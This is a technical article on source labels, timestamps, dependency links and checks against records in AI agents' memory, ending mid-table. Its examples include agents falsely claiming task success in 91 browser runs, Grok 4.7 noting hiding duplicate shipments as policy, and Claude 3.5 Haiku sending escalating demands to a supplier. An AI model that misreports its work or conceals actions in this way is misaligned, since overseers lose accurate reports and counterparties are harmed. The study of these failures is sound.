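# Source labels and checks against authoritative records for AI agents' memory

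## How an agent's own notes come to mislead it

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in a loop. At each step, the model reads a text called the prompt and names a tool to use, such as one that sends an email, looks up a bank balance or searches the web. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The harness also assembles the prompt and stores the agent's memory, the notes the agent writes to itself while it works and reads again later.

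Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that the economic usefulness of models depends on how well they can work for days or weeks without human help. This is hard because a language model can read only a limited amount of text in one call. That limit is its context window, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model also carries nothing over between calls, so it can't use anything from earlier calls that the harness leaves out of the prompt. A long job outgrows the window, and a new session starts with an empty one, so agents use stored notes to keep track of earlier work.

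A memory entry is a stored note that an agent can retrieve in a later step or session. The model writes the entry, the harness stores it, and either the harness or the model retrieves it when it seems relevant. The model then acts on the entry and writes new notes about the results.

An agent's notes can mislead it when they don't show what they were based on. The model call that creates or changes an entry has the information behind it in its prompt, such as a tool's output, a supplier's email, or its own guesswork. The later call that acts on the entry often has only the entry itself. "60 cans of cola in storage" reads the same whether the first call queried the storage system or assumed that the cola must be there by now. Using the same model for both calls doesn't help, because the second call has no memory of the first.

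### The delivery that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) documented how such a mistake unfolds. In this benchmark from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers through a search engine, orders by email, and receives the goods at a storage site a few days later. A sub-agent, a second model that stands in for a human worker, moves goods from storage to the machine, sets prices and collects cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula sets daily sales from price, weekday, season and weather. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

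A run lasts 2,000 messages, or ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs. The score is cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices. In the standard set-up, the model reads the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. For anything older, it can write, read and delete entries in three stores: a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store that returns an item by name, and a vector database that returns the texts closest in meaning to a query.

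In the typical failure, a supplier sends an email confirming an order and giving an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumes the goods have arrived, although they may not come until later in the day. It tells the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent returns an error because the storage site doesn't have the items. A person would wait for the arrival email or check the inventory again after lunch. The agents in the failed runs kept assuming the goods had arrived and looked for another cause of the error.

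In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days of trading, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed that its orders were still on the way and could not stock the machine. It wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, searched for a support team that does not exist, and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The worst o3-mini run began with the same mistake about orders in transit. The model later began typing its tool calls as plain text, and made no working call in the last 1,300 or so messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro also missed that its orders were still on the way, and wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half of its starting money left.

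Sonnet averaged $2,217.93, compared with $844.05 for the one human who tried the task, and in its best run it worked out that sales were higher on weekends. But in its worst run it sold nothing, and every model had runs that derailed.

Backlund and Petersson do not trace the false belief to a stored entry, and Sonnet never read back the long summaries it wrote to its scratchpad every day. The assumption was probably in the recent history that the harness feeds to the model at each step. The mechanism is the same as with stored notes, since the model's earlier output returns as input with nothing to mark it as a guess. A stored guess would be worse in one respect, because it stays in the database until something removes it, whereas a guess in the recent history eventually drops out of the context window.

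Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes related problems outside simulation, at seven office vending machines run by agents. The agents occasionally gave customers false information, for example about the status of special orders. According to the report, this can happen because the context window no longer holds the correct information or because the agent doesn't check its claim with a tool. In one episode, staff were slow to respond while customers asked for refunds, and the agent acting as chief executive described the delay in writing as a "nuclear" payment crisis. It also filled its notes and task list with practically meaningless entries in the same style.

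Backlund and Petersson tested GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. They also compared, across nine models, the day the window filled up with the day sales stopped. The correlation between the two was 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Nine averages can't establish much, and the window test used only one small model, so these data could hide a modest effect of context length. But they do count against the idea that agents fail at the moment they start to forget. In the delivery case, the agent misread a date and then relied on that misreading, although it had lost nothing from memory.

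The models in that study are now old, and current ones earn far more. Vending-Bench 2 starts with the same $500 and runs for a simulated year. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484.21, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,514.70, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach roughly $63,000, a figure the research group Epoch AI cites in its description of the test.

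Models still make memory errors on Vending-Bench, even though their scores have improved. The new version has proper note-taking and reminder tools, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page, but Andon Labs remarks in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that models "misremember prices all the time". The company therefore counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Claude Fable 5.2, a strong model by most other measures, came twelfth with $9,628.48. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi quotes Andon Labs' finding that it "struggles with memory", alongside timid ordering and weak negotiation. How much each weakness reduced its earnings is unknown.

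### Four ways for an entry to be wrong

An entry in an agent's memory can be observed, reported or inferred. An observed entry holds what a tool or sensor returned directly to the agent, such as a stock count from the storage system. A reported entry holds what a person, document or other system stated and the agent did not check, such as a supplier's promised delivery date. An inferred entry holds what the model concluded from other information. In the delivery case, a reported entry became an inferred one, but the wording did not show the change.

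Some notes are **false when written** because the agent misread a figure or copied down a claim that was never true. For example, an agent might note a price of $1.02 a can when the price in the email was $1.20, or record a dishonest supplier's claim as fact. Vending-Bench 2 deliberately includes suppliers that try bait-and-switch tactics.

**Inferred, but stored as fact.** "The cola has arrived" was a guess from a calendar. Such an entry may well turn out true, since most deliveries do come on the expected day. The defect is that the reader can't tell it from a count. (The kinds overlap: on the morning in question the entry was also false.)

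A **stale** entry was true when written but no longer is. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory only once, before an order arrived. After the goods came, it continued to accuse the supplier of keeping the money. It emailed every day, shortened its ultimatums from 30 days to one second, and at one point demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

An agent's note can lose its basis after it is written. Suppose an agent writes "Thursday's order will cover the weekend" because the order is confirmed, and then the supplier goes bankrupt. The note still looks sound, and it may come true if another supplier steps in, but the agent no longer has grounds for it. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a real case in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

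That last kind depends on a distinction that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws in its survey of how to record what agents do. An entry can influence an action without supporting it. For example, a false memory item can cause a purchase without justifying it. A log of which notes the model read before it acted records influence. Working out which conclusions are undermined when a note turns out to be wrong also requires a record of which notes support which conclusions.

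### How one error becomes several

The example below is invented, but its events follow the same order as those in the failed Vending-Bench runs. In it, the delivery van comes at 14:00 on day 8.

| Time | Entry | Where it came from | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | Supplier confirms 60 cans of cola, expected day 8 | Reported, in an email | Yes |
| Day 8, 08:00 | 60 cans of cola are in storage | Inferred from the date | Not until 14:00 |
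| Day 8, 08:30 | Restocking failed with 60 cans in storage, so the restocking system is faulty | Inferred from an observed error message and the 08:00 entry | No |
| Day 8, 09:00 | Place no more orders until the system is repaired | A rule drawn from the supposed fault | No grounds for it |
| Day 11 | No sales for three days because of the fault; prepare to close | Inferred from observed sales and the supposed fault | The sales figure is right, the cause is wrong |

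The agent made one unjustified step, at 08:00 on day 8, and ended with four bad entries. The later entries look better supported than they are because they use a false claim to explain real observations, the error message and the missing sales. The rule against new orders then produces more apparent evidence of the fault, because a machine without stock sells nothing. In this way, an agent that keeps writing to its own memory can create evidence that seems to confirm its mistake. Rules may also stay in memory after the facts behind them no longer hold. Agents do write such rules, and Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 had recorded hiding duplicate shipments as a policy in its notes.

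By the afternoon of day 8, the first false entry in the table has become true. An agent that queries the storage system on day 9 will find 60 cans, take its note as confirmed, and have more reason to blame the restocking system. It can detect the mistake only from the times, which show that the goods arrived after the attempt to load them. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run in Backlund and Petersson's study recovered by making this comparison. After hundreds of unproductive messages, the model reread an old delivery email, noted that its date was later than the failed restocking attempt, and went back to selling.

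### What each remedy can reach

The first remedy is to label each entry with its source, its time and the writer's confidence. The source label records whether the entry was observed, reported or inferred. If the cola entry were labeled "inferred from expected date, day 8, 08:00", a reader that ran into the restocking error would know to suspect that entry first. Labels help most with guesses stored as facts, and the time field at least shows how old a possibly stale entry is. They do little about a misread price, because "reported by supplier, day 4" can be an accurate label on a wrong number. Labels also work only if the writer applies them correctly and the reader pays attention to them.

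Comparison with outside records can catch the misread price. An authoritative source is the record that settles a question, as a bank's ledger settles a balance. A check is a fresh query to such a source about one remembered fact. Reconciliation is a systematic comparison of many notes with the source, in which the agent or its harness explains and corrects each difference. Both methods can catch entries that were false when written or have since gone stale, whatever their labels. The Vending-Bench agents had one tool that returned the stock in storage and another that returned the money balance, so a single query would have contradicted Gemini 1.5 Pro's claim that it had only a few dollars left. But queries take simulated time in Vending-Bench, and elsewhere they cost money and cause delay. Many entries also have no authoritative source. For example, no record in the simulation shows whether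 "the restocking system is faulty".

That entry can be overturned only by overturning the one it rests on. The third remedy addresses this with memory that people or software can correct, roll back to an earlier state and delete from. If the store keeps a link from the supposed fault to the 08:00 guess, the harness can withdraw the fault, the ban on orders and the plan to close once the guess is shown to be wrong. Withdrawing an entry means no longer presenting it as established, without claiming that it is false. These links let the harness find conclusions that have lost their support, which neither labels nor checks on single facts can do alone. The store can't discover on its own that the guess was wrong, so a check, a contradiction or a person has to reveal the error first.

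## What to record with each memory entry

A later call often has only the stored note to work from, so the harness has to save the note's background when the model writes it. Besides the note's text, the three remedies need eight fields: a source label, a pointer to the raw log (the unedited record of messages and tool results), when the fact was true, when the agent recorded it, when it was last checked, a confidence level, links to the entries the note is based on, and a link to the entry it replaces.

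### One delivery, written two ways

Suppose an agent that runs a vending machine has ordered 24 cans of cola. At 08:00 on day 8 it counts the stock and finds none. At 10:15 the supplier emails that it delivered the cans at 09:30. The agent could simply write:

> 24 cans delivered.

With all the fields, the entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry M-22 |
|---|---|
| Text | The supplier states that it delivered 24 cans of cola to storage |
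| Source label | Reported, by the supplier |
| Raw log | Message 412, the supplier's email |
| Time the fact held | Day 8, 09:30, according to the email |
| Time recorded | Day 8, 10:20 |
| Last checked | Never |
| Confidence | 0.8 that the cans are in storage |
| Rests on | No other entry |
| Replaces | M-17, "Supplier expects to deliver 24 cans of cola on day 8" |

If the agent has only the bare sentence on day 9, it may well send the sub-agent to fill the machine, pay the invoice and note that there are 24 cans in stock. With the full entry, it can see that the only evidence is a message from the party that wants the money and that it hasn't looked in storage since, so it can run one stock query to check whether the cans are there.

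If the query returns zero, the agent can open message 412 and quote it to the supplier, and the harness can find and withdraw the later entries based on M-22. The 08:00 count is still in memory because M-22 replaced only an earlier promise from the same supplier. If the email had overwritten the count, the agent would have lost the only figure it had obtained itself.

### Where an entry came from

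In a later call, the source label helps the agent decide how to check an entry that may be wrong. If the entry was observed, the agent can run the same tool again. If it was reported, the agent can compare it with a record that the reporter doesn't control. If it was inferred, the agent has to check the premises.

The pointer to the raw log helps settle disputes about what the writer read. If the agent noted $1.02 a can and the invoice charges $1.20, the original email shows whether the agent misread the price or the supplier raised it. The harness therefore has to keep the originals. Memobase, a memory product, deletes raw messages after processing them, according to *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), a paper on a competing system. Nobody can then go back to the messages to correct a mistake in the extraction.

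Database researchers call this kind of information provenance. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, define it as the origin of a piece of data together with the steps that brought it into the database. In their slides *Data Provenance* (2001), they remark that it is typically lost when people copy, transcribe or transform databases. They distinguish where-provenance, the place in the source from which a value came, from why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether the result exists.

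Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain why-provenance with a small travel portal that has one table of agencies and their phone numbers and another of tours. A query for agencies that offer boat tours returns "HarborCruz, 831-3000". The number's where-provenance is the phone field in HarborCruz's row of the agency table, because the number was copied from there. The answer's why-provenance also includes HarborCruz's boat trip to Monterey, because without that trip the agency wouldn't be in the results. If the number is wrong, the user should correct the phone field, but if HarborCruz has no boat tour, they should check the tour table. Finding the source of wrong data is a common reason to ask for where-provenance, as *Language-integrated provenance* (2016) notes.

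In an agent's memory, pointers to the raw log correspond to where-provenance, and dependency links correspond to why-provenance. A database can compute provenance from the query that produced an answer, but there is no such query when a language model reads three messages and writes its own sentence. Where-provenance also follows only exact copies, as *Provenance as Dependency Analysis* (2007) points out, so it can't trace a paraphrase. The harness therefore has to save the pointer while the writer's sources are still known.

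An entry may need pointers to more than one source. Zep (2026), a company that sells agent memory, gives the example of "Patient has a penicillin allergy", a note that a model put together from a clinic's record, a lab report and something the patient typed into a chat. A single source field would record only one of the three. It would also be inadequate when the software merges "J. Smith" and "John Smith" into one person whose facts came from different places.

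An entry should keep its sources, not just a verdict such as "verified", because a yes-or-no field set when the entry is written can't serve decisions that need different levels of verification. In Zep's example, even the patient's unverified remark is enough reason to block a prescription, but Zep recommends acting on a note that the patient has consented to a procedure only if every source has passed verification.

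### Why an entry needs two clocks

The time a fact changes differs from the time the agent learns of the change. The survey *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls the time an event occurs its valid time and the time a system records it the transaction time. A database that keeps both is bitemporal.

Take a van that unloads 24 cans at 14:00 on day 8. At 16:00 the agent, which hasn't looked in storage, orders 24 more from another supplier. At 09:00 on day 9 it finds the first batch, along with an arrival record that gives the time. Which times the agent keeps will affect what a later session makes of this:

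| Times in the entry | What a later session might conclude |
|---|---|
| Only day 8, 14:00 | The agent already knew about the cans when it ordered more, so the order was careless |
| Only day 9, 09:00 | The supplier delivered a day late |
| Both | The supplier was on time, and the agent ordered more because it didn't yet know |

Valid time is needed to answer questions about what was true in the world on a given date. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the example of asking where a user lived in February, which a system with validity dates can answer correctly even after the user has moved. Transaction time is needed to work out what information the agent had when it acted, such as when it placed an order. It is also the time to use when undoing damage from bad data. If a tool began returning wrong figures at noon on day 6, the suspect entries are those the agent recorded from then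 on, whatever dates they are about.

An event has a single valid time, while a state has a start and an end. "The supplier delivered 24 cans" will always be true, but "24 cans are in storage" stops being true when the first can leaves. An agent that stores deliveries as events and queries the storage system for the current count therefore has fewer entries to keep up to date.

Neither clock shows whether the agent has confirmed a fact since recording it. On day 12, a balance from day 5 deserves more trust if the agent compared it with the bank on day 11 than if the agent has only reread it. A separate field for the time of the last check helps the agent decide whether to query the source again. The harness should update this field only after a fresh query to an authoritative source, because retrieving an entry doesn't add evidence for it.

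### Confidence, support and replacement

Confidence helps an agent choose what to check first when it can't check everything. Each confidence value has to refer to a particular claim. In M-22, the agent can assign very high confidence to the claim that the supplier sent the email and much lower confidence to the claim that the cans are in storage. Confidence can't replace the source label, because a model may assign high confidence to a guess. The model also writes the number itself, so it may not match how often the model is right. Zhu and Wu's system attaches a confidence to each answer, but they list calibration as future work. In a calibrated system, answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten.

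Dependency links show which other entries lose support when an entry fails. They should keep each independent set of supporting entries separate instead of pooling them in one list. In the travel portal example, a second agency, BayTours, offers two boat tours. Either tour's row, together with BayTours' row in the agency table, is enough to put the agency in the answer. Why-provenance keeps these as two separate sets, which database researchers call witnesses. Lineage, an older notion, pools all three rows, so it doesn't show that BayTours would stay in the answer if one tour closed. Similarly, if a stock count and a delivery email each independently support an agent's entry "we can restock tomorrow", the agent should keep that entry after discovering that the email was false.

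It isn't clear whether the harness or the model should write these links. The harness can log every entry that was in the prompt when the model wrote a new one, but many of those won't have contributed to it. The model can list the entries it relied on, but the list may be wrong. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes a category called the candidate link, which marks a possible contribution to a claim without treating it as established support. A harness could store its own list as candidate links and the model's list as claimed support.

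The link to a replaced entry shows which of two conflicting notes applies and lets someone restore the old note if the change was a mistake. Zhu and Wu criticize the product Mem0 for overwriting or deleting the old value when a new one comes in, without keeping any history.

A harness also needs a rule for which memory entries may replace others. *Agent memory*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that a recent speculative note should not override an older approved decision just because it is newer. For the cola, a sensible rule would let only another count replace a count. The harness would keep the supplier's email alongside the count and mark the conflict as unresolved until the agent checks.

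### How three systems store these fields

Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, object that current agents can't tell what they have observed from what they believe. Their system, Hindsight, uses a model to sort notes into four stores: facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, opinions, and summaries of people or things. Each note records when the event started and ended, and when someone mentioned it.

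Hindsight's four stores don't quite match the distinction between observed, reported and inferred information. None of them is for unverified reports, so a supplier's claim about a delivery would presumably be stored with the world facts, alongside tool results. Hindsight's "observations" are summaries that a model writes from other notes. The prompt for writing them gives a judgment about John as a good example: "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach".

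Only opinions have a confidence score, from 0 to 1. When a new fact arrives, a model classifies how it affects a related opinion. Support raises the confidence by a fixed step α, weak counterevidence lowers it by α, and a contradiction lowers it by 2α. The published formula has no discount for repetition. If an agent stored the same guess three times in different words, and the model counted each as support, the confidence would rise each time.

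Hindsight also stores facts as long notes. It extracts two to five from a conversation, and each covers a whole exchange so that it makes sense on its own. This makes the notes harder to label. In "The supplier says the cans arrived, so the machine can be full by noon," the arrival is a report and the noon estimate is an inference, but a single label has to cover both.

Agent Zero Memory, from Zero Labs, keeps raw conversations and files separate from everything derived from them. Each derived item has an origin label (SCAN, INFER, DOC, DIALOGUE or MANUAL), a fixed creation time, and a pointer that leads back to the raw material, sometimes through summaries. When answering, the model must follow a rule called the citation lock. It may cite only items it opened during the search, and at least one cited item must support each claim. If it can't meet these conditions, it must decline to answer.

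Zhu and Wu go too far in concluding that fabrication is "structurally excluded". Software can ensure that the model opened what it cites, but it still takes judgment to decide whether the item supports the claim, and a model can accurately cite a false note. The paper also gives two incompatible descriptions of its most trusted store, which holds curated facts. In one passage, a language model distills the facts from the sources, and in another, a fixed procedure copies them from the user's own notes so that nothing can be invented.

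Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep's product, keeps each message or document word for word as an "episode", and a model extracts facts from the episodes. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes four times for each fact: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created it, and when the system marked it as expired. If a model finds that a new fact contradicts an old one, Graphiti sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date and keeps both facts. According to Zep, each fact also has a list of the episodes that produced, reaffirmed or invalidated it.

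Two details of the 2025 design would cause trouble in the vending business. Graphiti consistently prioritizes new information, so a supplier's email could cause it to mark a stock count as no longer valid. The published prompt also tells the model to use midnight when a text gives a date without a time. An email that says only "delivery on day 8" could therefore lead Graphiti to record the delivery as true from 00:00, fourteen hours before the van arrives. This is close to the mistake in the failed Vending-Bench runs, with the added problem that the timestamp would look exact.

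In that design, Graphiti passed the answering model the facts and their dates but not the episodes they came from. Zep now lets developers tag an episode with its source system or verification status, and search can filter facts by those tags. AAIF also mentions a user's report from January 2026 that Graphiti can overwrite the attributes of a person or thing, although it keeps old versions of relationships.

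| Field | Hindsight | Agent Zero Memory | Graphiti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | One of four stores; no separate place for unverified reports | One of five origins | Optional tags on the source |
| Raw log | Not in the published entry format, though Zhu and Wu credit it with a link to the source | Pointer to the raw material | List of episodes |
| Time the fact held | Start and end | In the timeline of events | Start and end |
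| Time recorded | Time of mention | Creation time | Created and expired |
| Last checked | None | None | None, but the episode list grows when a later source repeats the fact |
| Confidence | Opinions only | Promised for every derived item, but missing from the formal definition | None described |
| Rests on | Links for cause and similarity, not for support | Pointer to evidence, possibly through summaries | Links to episodes, not to other facts |
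| Replaces | No link described; summaries are rewritten | Old and new events both remain on the timeline | End date, and the episode that ended it |

The most striking gap in the table is the row for last checks, which is blank for all three systems. They were developed from memory for conversations, where the user is usually the best authority on what they said and there is often nothing else to check against.

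Filling in these fields costs money, mainly because a model has to extract and compare the facts. Zhu and Wu cite a measurement in which Zep used more than 600,000 tokens to process one conversation from the LoCoMo benchmark. The measurement comes from the paper on Mem0, a competitor of Zep, though Zhu and Wu call it independent. Zep says that recording the links costs little compared with the model calls, and that the company cut the cost of those calls by 40% in six months.

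### What the developers tested

Each group ran its own tests, mainly on two sets of questions about long conversations. LongMemEval has 500 questions, and in the version Zep and Hindsight used, each comes with about 115,000 tokens of chat. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions, by Zhu and Wu's count, about dialogues that span many sessions. A language model marks the answers. Removing the labels and measuring the change (an ablation) would show what they contribute.

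| System | LongMemEval | LoCoMo | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphiti, in Zep | 71.2% with GPT-4o | Not in the 2025 paper | None |
| Hindsight | 83.6% with a 20-billion-parameter open model; 91.4% with Gemini 3 Pro writing the answers | 83.18%; 89.61% | None |
| Agent Zero Memory | 95.60% | 93.60% | Search methods only |

GPT-4o scored 60.2% on LongMemEval with the whole conversation in its prompt, and 11 points higher with Zep. Zep also cut the typical response time from 28.9 to 2.6 seconds. If validity dates help, they should help most on questions about time and about facts that have changed. Scores on time questions rose from 45.1% to 62.4%. On changed facts, GPT-4o improved from 78.2% to 83.3%, but the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. These results are suggestive at best, because Zep also changed how the model searched and how much text it had to read. Rasmussen and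 colleagues say their experiments did not examine the links between facts and episodes.

On questions about what the assistant had said earlier, GPT-4o scored 80.4% with Zep and 94.6% with the full conversation. An agent that relies on extracted notes can miss details that the raw log still has, which is another reason to keep the log accessible.

Zep's other test, Deep Memory Retrieval, hardly distinguishes the systems. With GPT-4 Turbo, Zep scored 94.8% and MemGPT, an older memory system, scored 93.4%. The model scored 94.4% when given the full conversation with no memory system. Each conversation has only 60 messages, and Rasmussen and colleagues themselves call the benchmark inadequate.

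Hindsight's gain is much larger. The same 20-billion-parameter model scored 39.0% with the full conversation in its prompt and 83.6% with Hindsight. But besides separate stores, Hindsight adds four kinds of search, a model that reorders the results, and rewritten notes with explicit dates. Latimer and colleagues never tested it with the stores merged, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from separating them. They also kept the influence of opinions low because the benchmarks test factual recall, so the store that carries the confidence scores played little part in the results. The comparison with rival systems is loose because those scores come from other companies' reports. The first version of the paper also has a placeholder where the amount of text retrieved per question should be.

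Zhu and Wu ran an ablation only on search. With a fixed model, LongMemEval accuracy was 95.2% when the system could search by both meaning and wording, 94.0% by meaning alone and 93.4% by wording alone. They have yet to test removing any of the three stores, and they don't propose testing the removal of the origin labels or the citation lock. When they varied the model, eight models scored within 3.4 points of each other, and so they concluded that the memory drives the quality. That may be so, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the source labels from that of the rest of the memory.

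Zhu and Wu's system, which is designed to trace memories back to their sources, beat the next system, Mastra, by 0.73 points in a single run, or about four questions out of 500. Mastra condenses its history into a running log and deletes what it supersedes, and Zhu and Wu's comparison lists it as keeping no provenance after that step. Source fields may add little to this kind of recall, but more likely the questions don't measure their value, because a correct answer only has to repeat what someone said in a chat, whether or not it was true. An agent could answer every question correctly and still believe the supplier about the 24 cans.

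## Whether models label their own notes correctly

Labels help only if they are right, and the harness can fill in some fields of an entry without any judgment from the model. When an agent queries the storage system, the harness runs the query, so it can record which tool responded, when, and with what text. When an email comes in, the harness can record the sender and the time.

Other fields depend on what the note means. The note "The supplier states that it delivered 24 cans" repeats the supplier's email, while "24 cans are in storage" adds a conclusion. The harness cannot distinguish the two, because a model wrote both after reading the same email. The model that wrote a note usually has to judge whether the note restates its source or adds a conclusion, and how likely that conclusion is to be true.

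### What goes wrong when a model writes the note

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) compares the notes that memory systems wrote with the notes they should have written. Its dataset has 20 invented users, 30,073 generated rounds of conversation between them and an assistant, and 14,948 facts marked as worth storing. Human reviewers checked more than half of the sessions and rated 95.7% of the material correct. GPT-4o scored the memory systems.

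| System | Marked facts it stored | Accuracy of its notes | False remarks it ignored | Changed facts it updated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% |
| Mem0 with graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3% |

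Most of the inaccurate notes were ones the systems didn't need to write. Of the Mem0 notes that matched one of the marked facts, 86% were accurate. The published totals imply that only about one in seven of Mem0's other notes was accurate.

The false remarks test whether a system confuses speakers. The assistant sometimes mentions something untrue about the user, who neither confirms nor denies it. In one example, the assistant says that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported her. She thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph, but the system stores the claim about Mark. The systems stored between 19% and 55% of such remarks. Memobase did best, mainly because it stored so little of anything. A speaker field set by the harness would at least show that the claim about Mark came from the assistant.

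When a fact changed, most systems missed the update more than half the time, leaving a stale entry. They made a wrong update in under 2% of cases, but Chen and colleagues warn against giving that figure much weight, because the systems often hadn't stored the old fact. In a longer version of the test, with irrelevant chat added until each user had a million tokens of history, no system's notes were more than 46% accurate. MemOS, the strongest system on most measures, shares several authors with the benchmark.

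Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined source status directly in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, using 350 pairs of histories built from 50 customer service dialogues. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as that the user lives in Seattle. In one, the user makes the claim. In the other, it comes from a third-party report, a tool or the assistant, and the user never adopts it. A model then condenses each history into notes. If a note from the second history reads "The user lives in Seattle" without mentioning where the claim came from, it gives the claim a status its source didn't have. A judge model classified the notes without being shown which model had written them.

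Zhan and colleagues tested seven models with seven sets of note-writing instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some unconfirmed claims with a higher status than they had in the source. The other combination stored none of the 350 unconfirmed claims. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 17.8% with too high a status, and stored 8.2% with the status intact. When a model kept an unconfirmed claim, it therefore raised the claim's status about two times in three. GPT-5.5's low overall upgrade rate of 5.2% partly reflects how few of the claims it kept (11.2%).

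Better instructions greatly reduce upgrades. When the prompt marked the claim as something to keep, the models stored it 83.5% of the time and upgraded it in 55.8% of all cases. Zhan and colleagues then told the models to also preserve who said it, how certain the speaker was, and whether the user had endorsed it. The models still stored the claim 82.5% of the time, but they upgraded it in only 9.9% of all cases, or about one in eight of the claims they stored.

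The best labels came from having a model pick the message that best supports each stored note, then having software look up who sent that message and assign the label. Across 4,453 notes, 98.7% of these labels matched the reference labels, and only 0.6% were too permissive. With the labels attached, the share of test cases in which the agent took an unauthorized action fell from 16.9% to zero.

This method needs some adapting for an agent that runs a business. Zhan and colleagues' labels show what an entry permits, not how well it is supported. Under their policy, a user's statement can authorize an action, but a tool's output can't. For a stock count, the storage system is a more reliable source than the user, though it still can't establish that the owner wants to buy more. Knowing who sent a message also doesn't show whether the note goes beyond the message. If the model picked the supplier's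 email as the support for "24 cans are in storage", the software would label the note as reported, when it is an inference.

### Making every claim point to its evidence

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines provenance-role collapse as the confusion that follows when a memory stores evidence, conclusions and search aids as one kind of text. The paper's system, MemIR, uses separate types of record for verbatim passages, claims, and cues such as names and dates. A model writes the claims, and each one must point to at least one passage. Only claims can serve as facts in an answer. If a search finds a passage or a cue, the system follows its links to claims and discards the result if there are none.

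On BEAM-100K, a set of 400 questions about 20 long dialogues, MemIR scored 48.26, compared with 40.68 for SimpleMem, the next best system. On the questions about contradictions, MemIR scored 32.3 and SimpleMem 20.6. On LoCoMo questions that require combining several facts, MemIR scored 70.2, below the 74.8 that NEMORI scored with the same model.

Jin and colleagues evaluated the answers but not the accuracy of the pointers. As with Agent Zero Memory's citation lock, a model can still cite a passage that doesn't support its claim, but a person or a second model can check the claim against the passage. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing so many kinds of record takes extra computation.

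### Notes about the agent's own work

An agent also has to record whether its actions worked, and these records are sometimes very unreliable. A solo developer ran a browser agent 160 times, using two models (Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b) on four tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. After each run, a script checked the page against a success condition hidden from the agent. The agent failed but claimed success in 91 runs. It never reported a failure, although five other runs hit the step limit without reaching a conclusion.

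The developer's earlier runs with Llama 3.3 70B show how such a report can come about. The agent logged in to a website, saw a "Logout" link, and correctly inferred that the login had worked. Then it clicked the link, which logged it out. Its final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login." The agent correctly observed the login link but drew a false inference from it.

This is weak evidence about agents in general because neither model is among the strongest, nobody else has repeated the runs, and the results varied widely by task. Both models passed the login task every time and failed two others in at least 18 of 20 runs. With failure rates that high on simple tasks, the agent and the script may have understood the goal differently. Agents can also report failure when it is obvious, as Mistral Small did in 18 of 20 runs when the developer cut off the session halfway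 through by clearing the cookies. Still, a harness that checks the page after the last action and stores the result doesn't need to rely on the agent's account.

### How much a stated confidence is worth

If a model is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 notes it marks with 0.9 confidence are true. If only 70 are true, the model is overconfident by 0.2, and an agent that skips checks on those notes will act on 30 false ones instead of about 10.

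The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The 100 notes above would have an error of 0.2.

Recent models do fairly well on single questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports errors of 0.067 for GPT-5 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the 0.053 of the one human who took the test. Claude Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.141. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that on a harder test, which involved filling gaps in proofs, only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had respectable results, with errors of 0.12 to 0.13.

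The gap is much wider on long tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models to review finished patches and estimate the chance that each one worked. An agent makes a similar judgment when it notes "bug fixed" with a confidence level.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
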